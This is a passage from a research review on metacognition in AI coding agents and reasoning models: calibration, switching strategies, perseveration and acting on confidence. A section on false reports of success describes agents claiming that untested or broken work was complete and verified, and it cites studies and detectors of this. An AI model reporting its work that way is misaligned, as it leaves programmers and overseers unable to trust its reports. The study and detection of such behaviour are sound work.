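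| Model | Tasks solved | Overconfidence, ordinary review | Overconfidence, bug-finding | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 39 points | 26 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 points | 40 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 points | 20 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Overconfidence fell for every model, but a reviewer can achieve that just by lowering all its estimates. GPT's reviewers seem to have done this. Their estimates fell by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so looking for bugs gave a programmer no new information about which patches to reject. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failed patches and only 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These two models' reviewers may have found some of the faults, though neither model's gain in AUROC was statistically significant. The search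 also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

The evidence for using a different model as the reviewer is not encouraging, even though such a model need not share the author's mistakes. Before any work had started, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a small test on 25 tasks, reviewers built on GPT and Gemini each judged patches from both models. Both gave GPT's patches higher estimates, which may be because those patches were better. Both were also overconfident about both sets, so favouritism towards their own model's work cannot fully explain their optimism.

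### False reports of success

A programmer who leaves an agent to work alone often sees only its final report. If the agent has missed a failure, it will mistakenly report success. It may also have detected the failure and left it out, and the programmer can't tell from the report which happened.

Coding agents often make false or unsupported claims about their work in real use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from developers' sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, though some of the unsupported claims may have been true. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected, 69% overstated the success of the work.

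In one of their cases, a user reported that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and wrote that this would ensure the tables existed, but it had not confirmed that the code worked. It re-examined the code only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors. It then found that the code was discarding every database instruction, because each block of instructions began with a comment.

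Asking an agent to check its work again does not always help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, describes a case in which a developer told an agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were complete and the feature worked end to end. When the developer tried to use it, they got an error about a missing database column.

Admissions of failure appear more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every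 version it had run.

The developers' own tests suggest that newer models make fewer false reports. In June, Anthropic gave models records of coding work that contained clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asked them to summarise the work as if they had done it. Anthropic chose cases in which an earlier model had misled the user. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did so far less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's commentary on the system card, puts Mythos 5's rate at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

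Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting their work. Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. When a task called for a search tool that was unavailable, Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention the missing tool in its final message. These ratios show a large improvement, but they don't show how often Astra still misleads people.

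Progress has been less even than these comparisons suggest. Mythos 5 avoided inventing results in 87% of cases when Anthropic asked it to use tools it didn't have, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. The June card's list of the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers also includes a case in which it falsely reported that it had tested its work end to end.

These tests also measure reporting more than noticing. To do well on Anthropic's summary test, a model has to mention a failed test it has read about. In the database case there was no failed test to mention, and the agent would have had to run its code or reread it sceptically to find the problem. A model could become much more honest about the failures it notices without noticing many more of them. Anthropic also writes in the June card that there is no clear line between ignoring a mistake and missing it.

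Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that a better procedure can help with noticing failure. They built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work, using a list of common ways such claims go wrong. It scored 93% on macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector used only records from before the report, so a careful check at the time could have caught many of the false claims, at least if done by a model as strong as Astra.

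## Choosing a method and deciding when to change it

Once the coding agent detects that its third edit has failed, it has to choose whether to edit the payment function again, look for the cause somewhere else, or stop and report to the programmer. Each option takes at least some time and computing power.

The theory of rational metareasoning treats this as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald valued a piece of thinking by how much it is expected to improve the agent's next action, minus what is lost by taking the time to think. Thinking is therefore worthless if it could not change the agent's decision. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths applied the theory to human psychology in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017). On their account, people learn from experience how well and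 how fast each strategy tends to work on a given kind of problem, and they choose the one with the best expected result for the time it takes. This account is a more precise version of the mental library of strategies that Nelson and Narens described.

An agent that followed the theory would continue, switch or stop, whichever had the highest net expected gain. As failures accumulated, it would need to revise its estimate of the current method and compare that method with the alternatives.

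### What three failures show

Suppose the coding agent starts out 80% sure that the bug is in the payment function. If the bug is there, each edit to the function has a 50% chance of fixing it. If the bug is somewhere else, every edit will fail.

A workable method has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of failing three times in a row. Before the agent starts, there is therefore a 10% chance (80% of 12.5%) that the method is workable but will fail three times, and a 20% chance that it is hopeless and certain to fail. After three failures, only these two possibilities remain, and the hopeless one is twice as likely. The agent's confidence that its method is workable should have fallen from 80% to one third.

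| Failures so far | Chance that the method is workable | Chance that the next edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

The belief should fall more slowly when even a good method rarely works. If a workable method succeeded on only one try in ten, three failures would lower the agent's belief from 80% to just 74%. It can therefore be sensible to keep trying a method for finding a proof after more failures than would be reasonable when correcting a typo. The calculation also assumes that each edit is a new attempt. An agent that repeats an edit will probably fail for the same reason, and will learn almost nothing about whether a different edit to the function could work.

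### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose fixing the bug is worth 100 points and the agent has time for one more attempt. If it continues, it loses 10 points and has a true 20% chance of success, so the expected value is 20 − 10 = 10 points. If it switches, it loses 20 points, because it has to read unfamiliar code, but it has a 50% chance of success, so the expected value is 50 − 20 = 30 points. Stopping is worth 0 points.

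An agent that uses these numbers will switch. An overconfident agent that estimates its current method's chance of success at 70% will value continuing at 60 points and stay with it. On average, it will score 20 points less than if it had switched.

The error does harm only because it changes the decision. Continuing looks better than switching whenever the agent thinks continuing has more than a 40% chance of success, so an agent that believed the chance was 35% would be overconfident but still choose correctly. An agent that overestimated both methods' chances by 35 percentage points would also choose correctly, since it would value continuing at 45 points and switching at 65. Overestimating both methods equally is more harmful when the right choice is to stop. If the true chances were 5% for continuing and 10% for switching, both would lose points on average, but this agent would expect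 to gain 30 points by continuing and would carry on.

The loss of 20 also depends on the agent having only one attempt left. If it could try one method and then the other, and the first failure did not change the second method's chances, it would lose only 1 point on average by starting with the worse method (34 instead of 35). An agent can lose much more if its estimate stays at 70% through repeated failures. This makes it worrying that the Claude Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment grew more overconfident as they worked. Models also have the separate problem of not acting on their estimates, in which case even an accurate estimate doesn't help.

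### Choosing the first method

A model that chooses a good method first may not need to switch later. *Before you ‹think›, monitor* (Oh, 2025) presents a procedure in which a model rates a problem's difficulty, picks one of 20 listed strategies, solves the problem, and scores its own solution. If the score is too low, the model revises its difficulty rating and chooses again, up to three times in all.

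On 659 school arithmetic problems, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B solved 75% with this procedure and 68% with a method in which it repeatedly criticised and rewrote its answer. The new procedure needed fewer attempts per problem, 1.3 instead of 2.0, but took about 38% longer. Oh suggests that choosing a strategy first helps a model avoid bad starts, and cites research by Luo and colleagues in which models that began with a poor line of reasoning did nearly 20% worse and rarely recovered.

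The experiment is weak evidence for that explanation. Oh's procedure also changed the prompts, the amount of text the model could write and the randomness of its answers, so the gain may not have come from the choice of strategy. Oh also didn't compare the procedure with having the model answer the question directly. The model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, dates from 2024, and reasoning models now do some planning without being told to.

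### Persisting too long

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is a standard psychological test of whether people can drop a method that has stopped working. A person matches each new card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. The tester says whether each match is right but doesn't reveal the rule. After a while the tester changes the rule without saying so, and matches that were right become wrong. Continuing to use the old rule is called perseveration.

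In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a text version of the card-sorting test to 16 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rule changed after each block of 12 cards, from shape to colour to number, and then the sequence repeated. Average accuracy was 80% in the first block, 44% in the second and 26% in the third, then rose to 76% when the rule returned to shape. Many models had apparently kept matching by shape, which Li and colleagues call a "shape sink". The two best models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 81% of all the cards right, but they too did markedly worse in the third block.

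This probably overstates how rigid the models were. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the rule could change, so a model might reasonably have treated the first few errors as its own mistakes. The prompt printed in the paper also lists two cards with the number one and none with the number three. If the models saw that version, some cards had two correct matches under the number rule and others had none, which may partly explain why accuracy was lowest under that rule.

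Newer models do much better. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models, the newest of them from late 2025, and changed the rule after five correct matches in a row. A model's score for each rule was five divided by the number of guesses it took, so a player who needed one wrong guess to discover each change would score about 0.83. The researchers also measured perseveration, as the share of turns on which a model used a rule that the feedback had already ruled out. These are the results for seven of the models on the harder version, which had a fourth possible rule:

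| Model | Score, text | Perseveration, text | Score, images | Perseveration, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0% | 0.79 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 1% | 0.81 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 1% | 0.71 | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.83 | 1% | 0.08 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0% | 0.28 | 35% |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.31 | 68% | 0.08 | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 51% | 0.07 | 79% |

Eleven people who could also see their earlier turns averaged 0.83 on text and 0.81 on images, so the best models did about as well as people. Part of the improvement over *Reflection-Bench* may come from the prompt, which told models that an error meant either a mistake or a change of rule. The test therefore shows that these models can switch when warned that they may need to, but the programmer with the payment bug is unlikely to warn them.

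How often a model perseverated could depend on the form of the task. Grok 4.1 Fast almost never perseverated on text but did so on 42% of turns with images, although the rules were the same. It may have misread the cards and so misunderstood the feedback. An agent could likewise keep using a bad method in an unfamiliar programming language but drop it promptly in a familiar one.

Haznitrama and colleagues also counted the errors a model made after getting three matches in a row right, when it had apparently found the rule. On the harder text version, GLM 4.5V made no such errors. It kept every rule it found, but it also kept trying rules it had already seen fail. Qwen3-VL-235B got 48% of these later turns wrong, so it abandoned rules that worked as well as returning to rules that didn't. A model can therefore persist too long and switch too soon in the same test, and making it more willing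 to switch would fix only the persistence.

### Switching too soon

Some simple rules for switching prevent perseveration but make models overreact to bad luck. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, a model chose repeatedly between two options, one that won 80% of the time and one that won 20%, and the odds reversed halfway through. Most models stayed with an option after a win and switched after a loss. This let them adapt to the reversal, but it also made them leave the better option whenever it lost by chance, which was one time in five. In a related game, the winning option changed after every second turn, and none of the 16 models learned to anticipate the change instead of reacting to each loss.

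Reasoning models can do something similar while working on a single problem, dropping a promising line of reasoning before following it far enough to get the answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) called this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, which studied Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on hard mathematics and science questions. On average, the models' wrong answers contained 418% more changes of approach than their right answers and used 225% more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

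In one example, QwQ had to find a value from two equations. In its first 411 tokens, it recognised that both equations described ellipses and proposed looking for points the curves shared. This would have worked, but QwQ moved on to 24 other lines of thought, wrote about 7,270 more tokens, and then guessed the answer.

The averages alone don't show that switching causes errors, because a model that can't solve a problem will try many approaches. Wang and colleagues therefore showed two other models the correct answer and had them judge whether each abandoned idea could have led to it. The judges approved at least one idea in over 70% of the wrong answers. But in a check on 55 unsuccessful lines of thought, they wrongly approved about 18%. At that rate, if the errors were independent, the judges would have an 87% chance of approving at least one idea in an answer with ten hopeless ones. So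 the 70% figure could be largely due to the judges' mistakes.

Wang and colleagues' better evidence comes from an experiment in which they made words such as "alternatively" less likely for the first 600 tokens of each new line of thought. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although it used fewer than half as many switching words. Most of its switches had apparently done little harm to accuracy, though they had made its answers longer. Telling DeepSeek-R1 in the prompt to complete every idea and not give up halfway barely reduced its switching and did not improve accuracy.

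Frequent switching may be more useful as a sign that an answer is wrong. Because wrong answers tend to be long, Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model the same question several times and keeping the shortest answer, a rule proposed by Raoof and Dimakis. With four attempts, this raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 74% to 81%. The length of the model's reasoning helped predict whether its answer was right, and a simple rule outside the model could use that information.

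*SmartSwitch* (2025) likewise found that premature switching was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models rarely changed direction on their own, and that answers in which they did were also less often right. Wang and colleagues found such changes more frequent, perhaps because they counted them differently. But accuracy improved when the researchers behind the 2026 paper prompted a model to change direction, especially where it had been uncertain. Reconsidering can evidently help, so the models' own changes of direction may be linked to wrong answers because they come at the wrong moments, or because they are most common on problems the models can't solve.

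Preventing a model from ever switching ideas would also prevent useful switches. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, tried to train models to distinguish useful switches from unhelpful ones. They found the points where a model changed direction and made it finish the earlier idea by suppressing words such as "wait" and "however". If that idea led to the right answer, they trained the model to prefer finishing it to switching. They used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

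The trained models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Although the training used only mathematics, accuracy on programming problems also rose, by 3 to 11 points. Peng and colleagues discarded every idea that failed when the model finished it, so none of the training examples showed a case where switching was right. This could have taught the models to persist too long, but the accuracy gains suggest that they didn't do so often enough to outweigh the benefit.

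The paper appeared in October 2026, but it tested models from 2025. The methods used to study underthinking require a model's full written reasoning, which the developers of the strongest closed models have generally not released. Outsiders therefore have difficulty measuring how often Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra drops a good idea too early. The two models' mathematics results show that premature switching does not stop them from solving very difficult problems, but they do not measure how much effort it wastes.

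Reasoning models also have the opposite fault. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep returning to versions of a problem it had already explored. A model that changes its approach 20 times may be cycling through the same four ideas, so the number of switches is a poor measure of flexibility.

### How training strengthens backtracking and checking

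Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. If attempts that contain "this won't work, so let me try something else" succeed more often, training will make such passages more common, even if nobody tells the model to reconsider.

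Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The models played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similarly low level and were then trained identically, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

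Before the training, Qwen already checked intermediate results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. This gave it an advantage that its starting score did not show. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviors that sometimes appear in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama.

To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on written examples of backtracking and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, provided they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text did not help, so the benefit did not come merely from having room to write more. When the examples demonstrated four habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal-setting and working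 backwards from the target.

The experiment used one arithmetic game and two very small models, but the principle seems to hold more widely. Gandhi and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1 with showing, on a much larger scale, that fairly simple reinforcement learning could make a model search through possible solutions in its written reasoning.

Such training doesn't necessarily teach a model to make good decisions about when to switch. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that tries 20 ideas before reaching the solution gets the same reward as one that follows the right idea from the start. Giving up gets no reward, even when the model has no realistic chance of solving the problem. The model therefore has an incentive to keep trying and none to stop and ask for help, even though the programmer would often want it to. Developers can change this by penalizing length or rewarding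 honest admissions of failure.

### Reflection that changes nothing

Written reflection is also an unreliable sign of how much a model checks its work. Early in training on Countdown, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it mostly stopped commenting and tried combinations until it found the answer. Someone counting the remarks would have concluded that it was checking less, when it had only stopped describing its checks.

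Models also write a great deal of reflection that has no effect on their answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1's 685 billion, on five sets of mathematics problems. They located every point where a model reached a possible answer and counted the text between one such point and the next as a reflection.

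More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged or replaced one right answer with an equivalent one. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

But a check that confirms an answer isn't necessarily wasted. If a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a perfect check would confirm it 80% of the time. Raising accuracy from 80% to 82% would mean correcting a tenth of the errors, which might well be worth the extra computation on an important problem. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after the first answer. If a model tries algebra, gets stuck and switches to geometry before it has any answer, the switch doesn't count as a reflection, even if it solves the problem. Their results therefore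 conflict less than they seem to with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that backtracking helps.

Kang and colleagues found that training on reflection made models better at solving problems but not much better at correcting themselves. They trained two ordinary models on solutions that stopped at the first answer or continued through as many as six. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and reflection after the first answer contributed only 0.3 points.

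The eight reasoning models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. This seems backwards by Russell and Wefald's standard, because checking is most useful when the first answer is likely to be wrong.

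## Why models often fail to act on their own doubts

Suppose someone asks the coding agent, after its third failed edit, how likely the next edit is to work. It gives an estimate of 10%, then makes the edit. This is not necessarily a monitoring-action gap. If a failed edit wastes little time and does little harm, a 10% chance of success may be worth taking. The agent might also have produced the number only because someone asked for it, in which case it had no doubt to act on.

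A good test therefore records the model's confidence on each task before the model has any choice to make. The model then gets the same tasks again with another option, such as declining, and with stated gains and losses. If it takes on a task that its earlier confidence implies it should decline, it has failed to act on its own doubts. Measuring confidence after the choice is less informative, because the model may report a number that fits what it has just done.

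### Raising the price of a mistake

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the prompt. If the model's confidence is c and the penalty is λ, answering earns c − (1 − c)λ points on average, which is positive only when c is above λ/(1 + λ). A model should therefore be at least 50% sure before answering when the penalty is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100.

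The ten models, which included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many disciplines, GPT-5 mini's average confidence was 67%. When the penalty was 10 or more, its choices matched what its confidence implied only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

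The researchers then worked out how many points each model would have earned if an outside rule had applied the formula to its stated confidence. Every model would have done better, but on Humanity's Last Exam none would have reached zero, the score for declining every question. The models were therefore overconfident as well as failing to act on their doubts, and overconfidence can hide that failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices matched its confidence 62% of the time, the highest rate of the ten models, probably because its confidence was often high enough to justify answering. It still lost more points than GPT-5 mini.

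*MetaLoop* (Petrova, Burden and Wynne), a benchmark from the research-recruitment company Prolific, tested 12 frontier models and 460 people on seven tasks that cover monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. Most of the models gave usable confidence signals but didn't act on them appropriately, and only one combined good calibration with rational wagers. Neither is much use without the other. A model that is always 95% sure can lose heavily even if it bets rationally on that belief, and a well-calibrated model can waste its knowledge by staking the same amount on everything.

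People also had a gap between monitoring and action, but theirs came from loss aversion, whereas the models were overconfident. People were clearly better than the models only at detecting when a question needed clarification. Petrova and colleagues have so far published only a summary, with a preprint to follow. The summary omits the models' names and the criteria for good calibration and rational wagers, so it is unclear how far short the other 11 models fell.

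### Evidence that confidence does guide choices

The best evidence that models do act on their doubts comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four older models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 3 27B, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. They then asked the same questions again and let the models decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did.

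The researchers also changed the signal directly in Gemma. They measured the difference between the model's internal activity when it was confident and when it was unsure, then added or subtracted that difference as it processed new questions. At the strongest settings, Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Most of this effect came through changes in confidence, so at least one model's doubts can cause it to decline to answer.

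However, GPT-4o did not use its confidence very well. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer every question and only 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. If its confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions where its confidence was highest would have given an accuracy of about 94%. Even an AUROC of 0.80 would have given about 86%.

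The prompt also encouraged caution. It told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, still declined only 4% of questions. The researchers left it out of the analysis, though it may have had the widest gap.

In a final stage, the prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given percentage, and they declined more often as that percentage rose. Gemma did this reliably only after the researchers reworded the prompt. The models in the penalty experiment had to work out the threshold themselves, which may be part of why they ignored it. If so, the programmer would do better to write "ask me if you are less than 80% sure" than "mistakes here are very expensive". This is only a guess, since the two experiments used different models and questions.

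The apparent size of the gap also depends on how researchers measure confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models without reasoning, its AUROC was typically 0.13 to 0.20 higher for the decision. Confidence calculated from the models' probabilities predicted both about equally well, and it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash, stated confidence also tracked the decision more closely than it tracked correctness.

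Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is closer to a report of how likely the model is to keep its answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is right. A model can therefore act consistently with its stated confidence while failing to use better evidence in its own probabilities. Tests that rely on stated confidence would miss this, but they are the only tests outsiders can run on many deployed models.

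### Possible causes

Training is a plausible cause, since a model rewarded only for right answers gains nothing by giving up. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that developers often optimise systems to provide answers instead of acknowledging uncertainty. This would explain why models kept answering when each mistake carried a 100-point penalty, but none of these experiments varied the training to check.

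The signal may also not exist when it would be useful. Researchers usually get a confidence estimate by stopping to ask for one, and a model working on a task may never produce one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied open models that stated their confidence as they reasoned. Their stated confidence did not reflect errors in the reasoning, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 it had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Yet the models responded when the researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty into their text. Monitoring therefore failed in these models while regulation partly worked, the opposite of the usual account. The models were fairly small and had no special training in reasoning, so stronger ones may differ.

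There may also be no real conflict inside the model. Philosophers call going against one's own better judgement "akrasia". *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) considers a model that asserts that a piece of code can be exploited and then, when asked about its evidence, says that its analysis does not justify the conclusion. The two statements may differ only because the prompts did. To show akrasia, the conclusion and the doubt about it would each have to keep influencing what the agent does. If the coding agent wrote that its approach was failing, saved a copy of the original file in case it had to undo the work, and still kept making the same edit, that would be better evidence of akrasia than the remark alone.

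None of the experiments that name their models included the GPT-6 or Claude Fable series, so these results can't show whether newer training has narrowed the gap between models' doubts and their actions.

### Taking the decision away from the model

A developer could try to close the gap by giving the model better information about itself, telling it how to use that information, or making the decision for it. In *MIRROR*, the independent researcher Jason Wang (2026) compared all three. Wang measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subjects, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and classed a subject as weak for a model if its accuracy there was below its median across the eight. The models then worked on two-part tasks, with each part from a different subject. They could answer a part themselves, use a tool or pass it on.

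The main measure is the confident failure rate, the share of parts in weak subjects that a model answered on its own and got wrong. The last two columns below cover all subjects but only 11 of the models. The accuracy figures are calculated from Wang's totals.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts the model answered itself | Accuracy on those parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 90% | 36% |
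| Model sees its own scores | 0.605 | 85% | 37% |
| Scores plus an instruction to use them | 0.514 | 77% | 38% |
| Outside router decides | 0.143 | 46% | 46% |

The router is software that uses the model's scores to decide which parts the model may answer. Wang concludes that only such a constraint works and that making agents safer requires external scaffolding more than better self-knowledge.

The fall from 0.600 to 0.143 is much less impressive than it looks. A part that the model passes on never counts as a failure, even if nobody solves it, so a router that stopped the model from doing anything would score a perfect 0. In one of Wang's comparisons, a router that takes away every part in a weak subject scores 0, while passing on the same number of parts according to the model's confidence in each one leaves a failure rate of about 32%. But the confidence-based method also passes on parts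 in strong subjects, where preventing a failure does not improve the score.

Accuracy on the parts that models kept is a fairer test of whether the router chose well. It rose from 36% to 46%, a much smaller improvement. The models also produced fewer right answers in total, because they attempted about half as many parts.

Whether this helps the user depends on how often the people and tools that take over the remaining parts are right. In one of Wang's estimates, the models alone succeed on 37% of parts. Adding the router raises this to 72% if the people and tools are always right, and to 47% if they are right half the time, which is about how often they were right in a sample of 540 parts. At that lower accuracy, sending them a random half of the parts would have raised success to about 44%. Most of the ten-point gain therefore comes from giving parts to people and tools that are more accurate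 than the models, and only about four points come from choosing which parts to give.

In one of the other two conditions, showing models their own scores made no significant difference to confident failures, so a lack of information probably wasn't the main cause of the gap. In the other, telling them how to use the scores significantly reduced confident failures, which contradicts the paper's claim that only architectural constraint works. However, accuracy on the parts they kept barely changed, so the instruction made the models more cautious without making them much better at choosing when to be cautious.

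The order of the four conditions in *MIRROR* is more trustworthy than the size of the differences between them, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. *MIRROR* gives the router's reduction in failures as 76%, 62%, about 60% and 53%, partly because the analyses differ, and it labels the same graph as covering both 10 models and 16. The paper also has a single author, and most of the models it tested are old, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only leading proprietary model included.

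### Software that acts on the model's confidence

*MIRROR*'s router used average scores for whole subjects. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) showed that a scaffold can also act on a model's doubts about a particular question. They first asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving each of 100 problems. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when they were less sure. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, which is sensible, while several open-weight models wrote more.

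Reasoning length is a debatable measure of regulation, because a problem that a model cannot solve may warrant less effort. The models also could not start again in a fresh conversation, so some of their apparent failure to act was due to a lack of opportunity.

The researchers' scaffold gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 that opportunity. It works in four steps:

1. The model rates how likely it is to know the answer, without trying to solve the problem.
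2. It solves the problem and rates its confidence in the result.
3. A statistical rule, fitted to the model's record on the earlier 100 problems, uses both ratings to accept the answer or order another attempt. The new attempt sees the previous answers and the model's reasons for doubt, but not the full reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake.
4. If there were several attempts, a fresh copy of the model picks one of the answers without seeing the confidence ratings.

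Cao and colleagues compared the scaffold with other ways of spending extra computing power on the same 1,859 questions, which covered science, programming and images:

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Four attempts, then a model gives a final answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
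| Scaffold using the model's confidence | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The scaffold beat the four-attempt method at little more than half the cost. But the four-attempt method achieved over 5 of the scaffold's 8.6-point gain without using confidence, so much of the improvement may come simply from trying again. In a smaller experiment on 100 questions, the scaffold got 47% right, and assigning attempts at random, with the same average number per question, got 45.7%. The margin of error was about ten points, so that experiment can't show that confidence improved accuracy.

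There is better evidence that confidence helped the scaffold decide when to stop. In the same small experiment, the first answers it accepted were right 77% of the time, compared with 43% when it stopped at random. In the main results, accuracy rose from 16% to 42% on the questions where the model had been least confident and fell from 67% to 64% where it had been most confident. But the scaffold rarely retried the confident answers, so this doesn't show that retrying them would have been useless.

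Confidence was much less useful for choosing between answers to the same question. Taking the most confident of four attempts gave 44% accuracy, the same as a single attempt. The model's confidence apparently reflected how hard a question was, but gave little indication of which answer was right. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) similarly found that the confidence of 20 models on knowledge questions mostly reflected a shared sense of difficulty. This shared sense is enough for deciding which questions to retry, even if it reveals little about the particular model.

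The same scaffold may not work for other models. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 passed all the researchers' checks of calibration and discrimination, and it was the only one they ran in the scaffold. Gemini 3 Flash discriminated well, but its stated probabilities were off by about 50 points on average. A fitted rule could correct that error, as the programmer could correct Model B's forecasts. Such a rule could help Gemma 4 much less, because its confidence before solving a problem was little better than chance at separating successes from failures.

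A confidence rule also can't identify every task that an agent should leave unfinished. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) separates an agent's chance of success from whether the available information and environment justify completing the task. For example, the coding agent may be able to refund the customers the shop charged twice, but it should ask first if nobody has said whether the shop should refund them.

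A system can therefore regulate itself even when the model inside it does little regulating. Sonnet 4.6 tries again when it is unsure if it has this scaffold, but may otherwise give its first answer. The operator can also remove the scaffold or change its threshold without altering the model.

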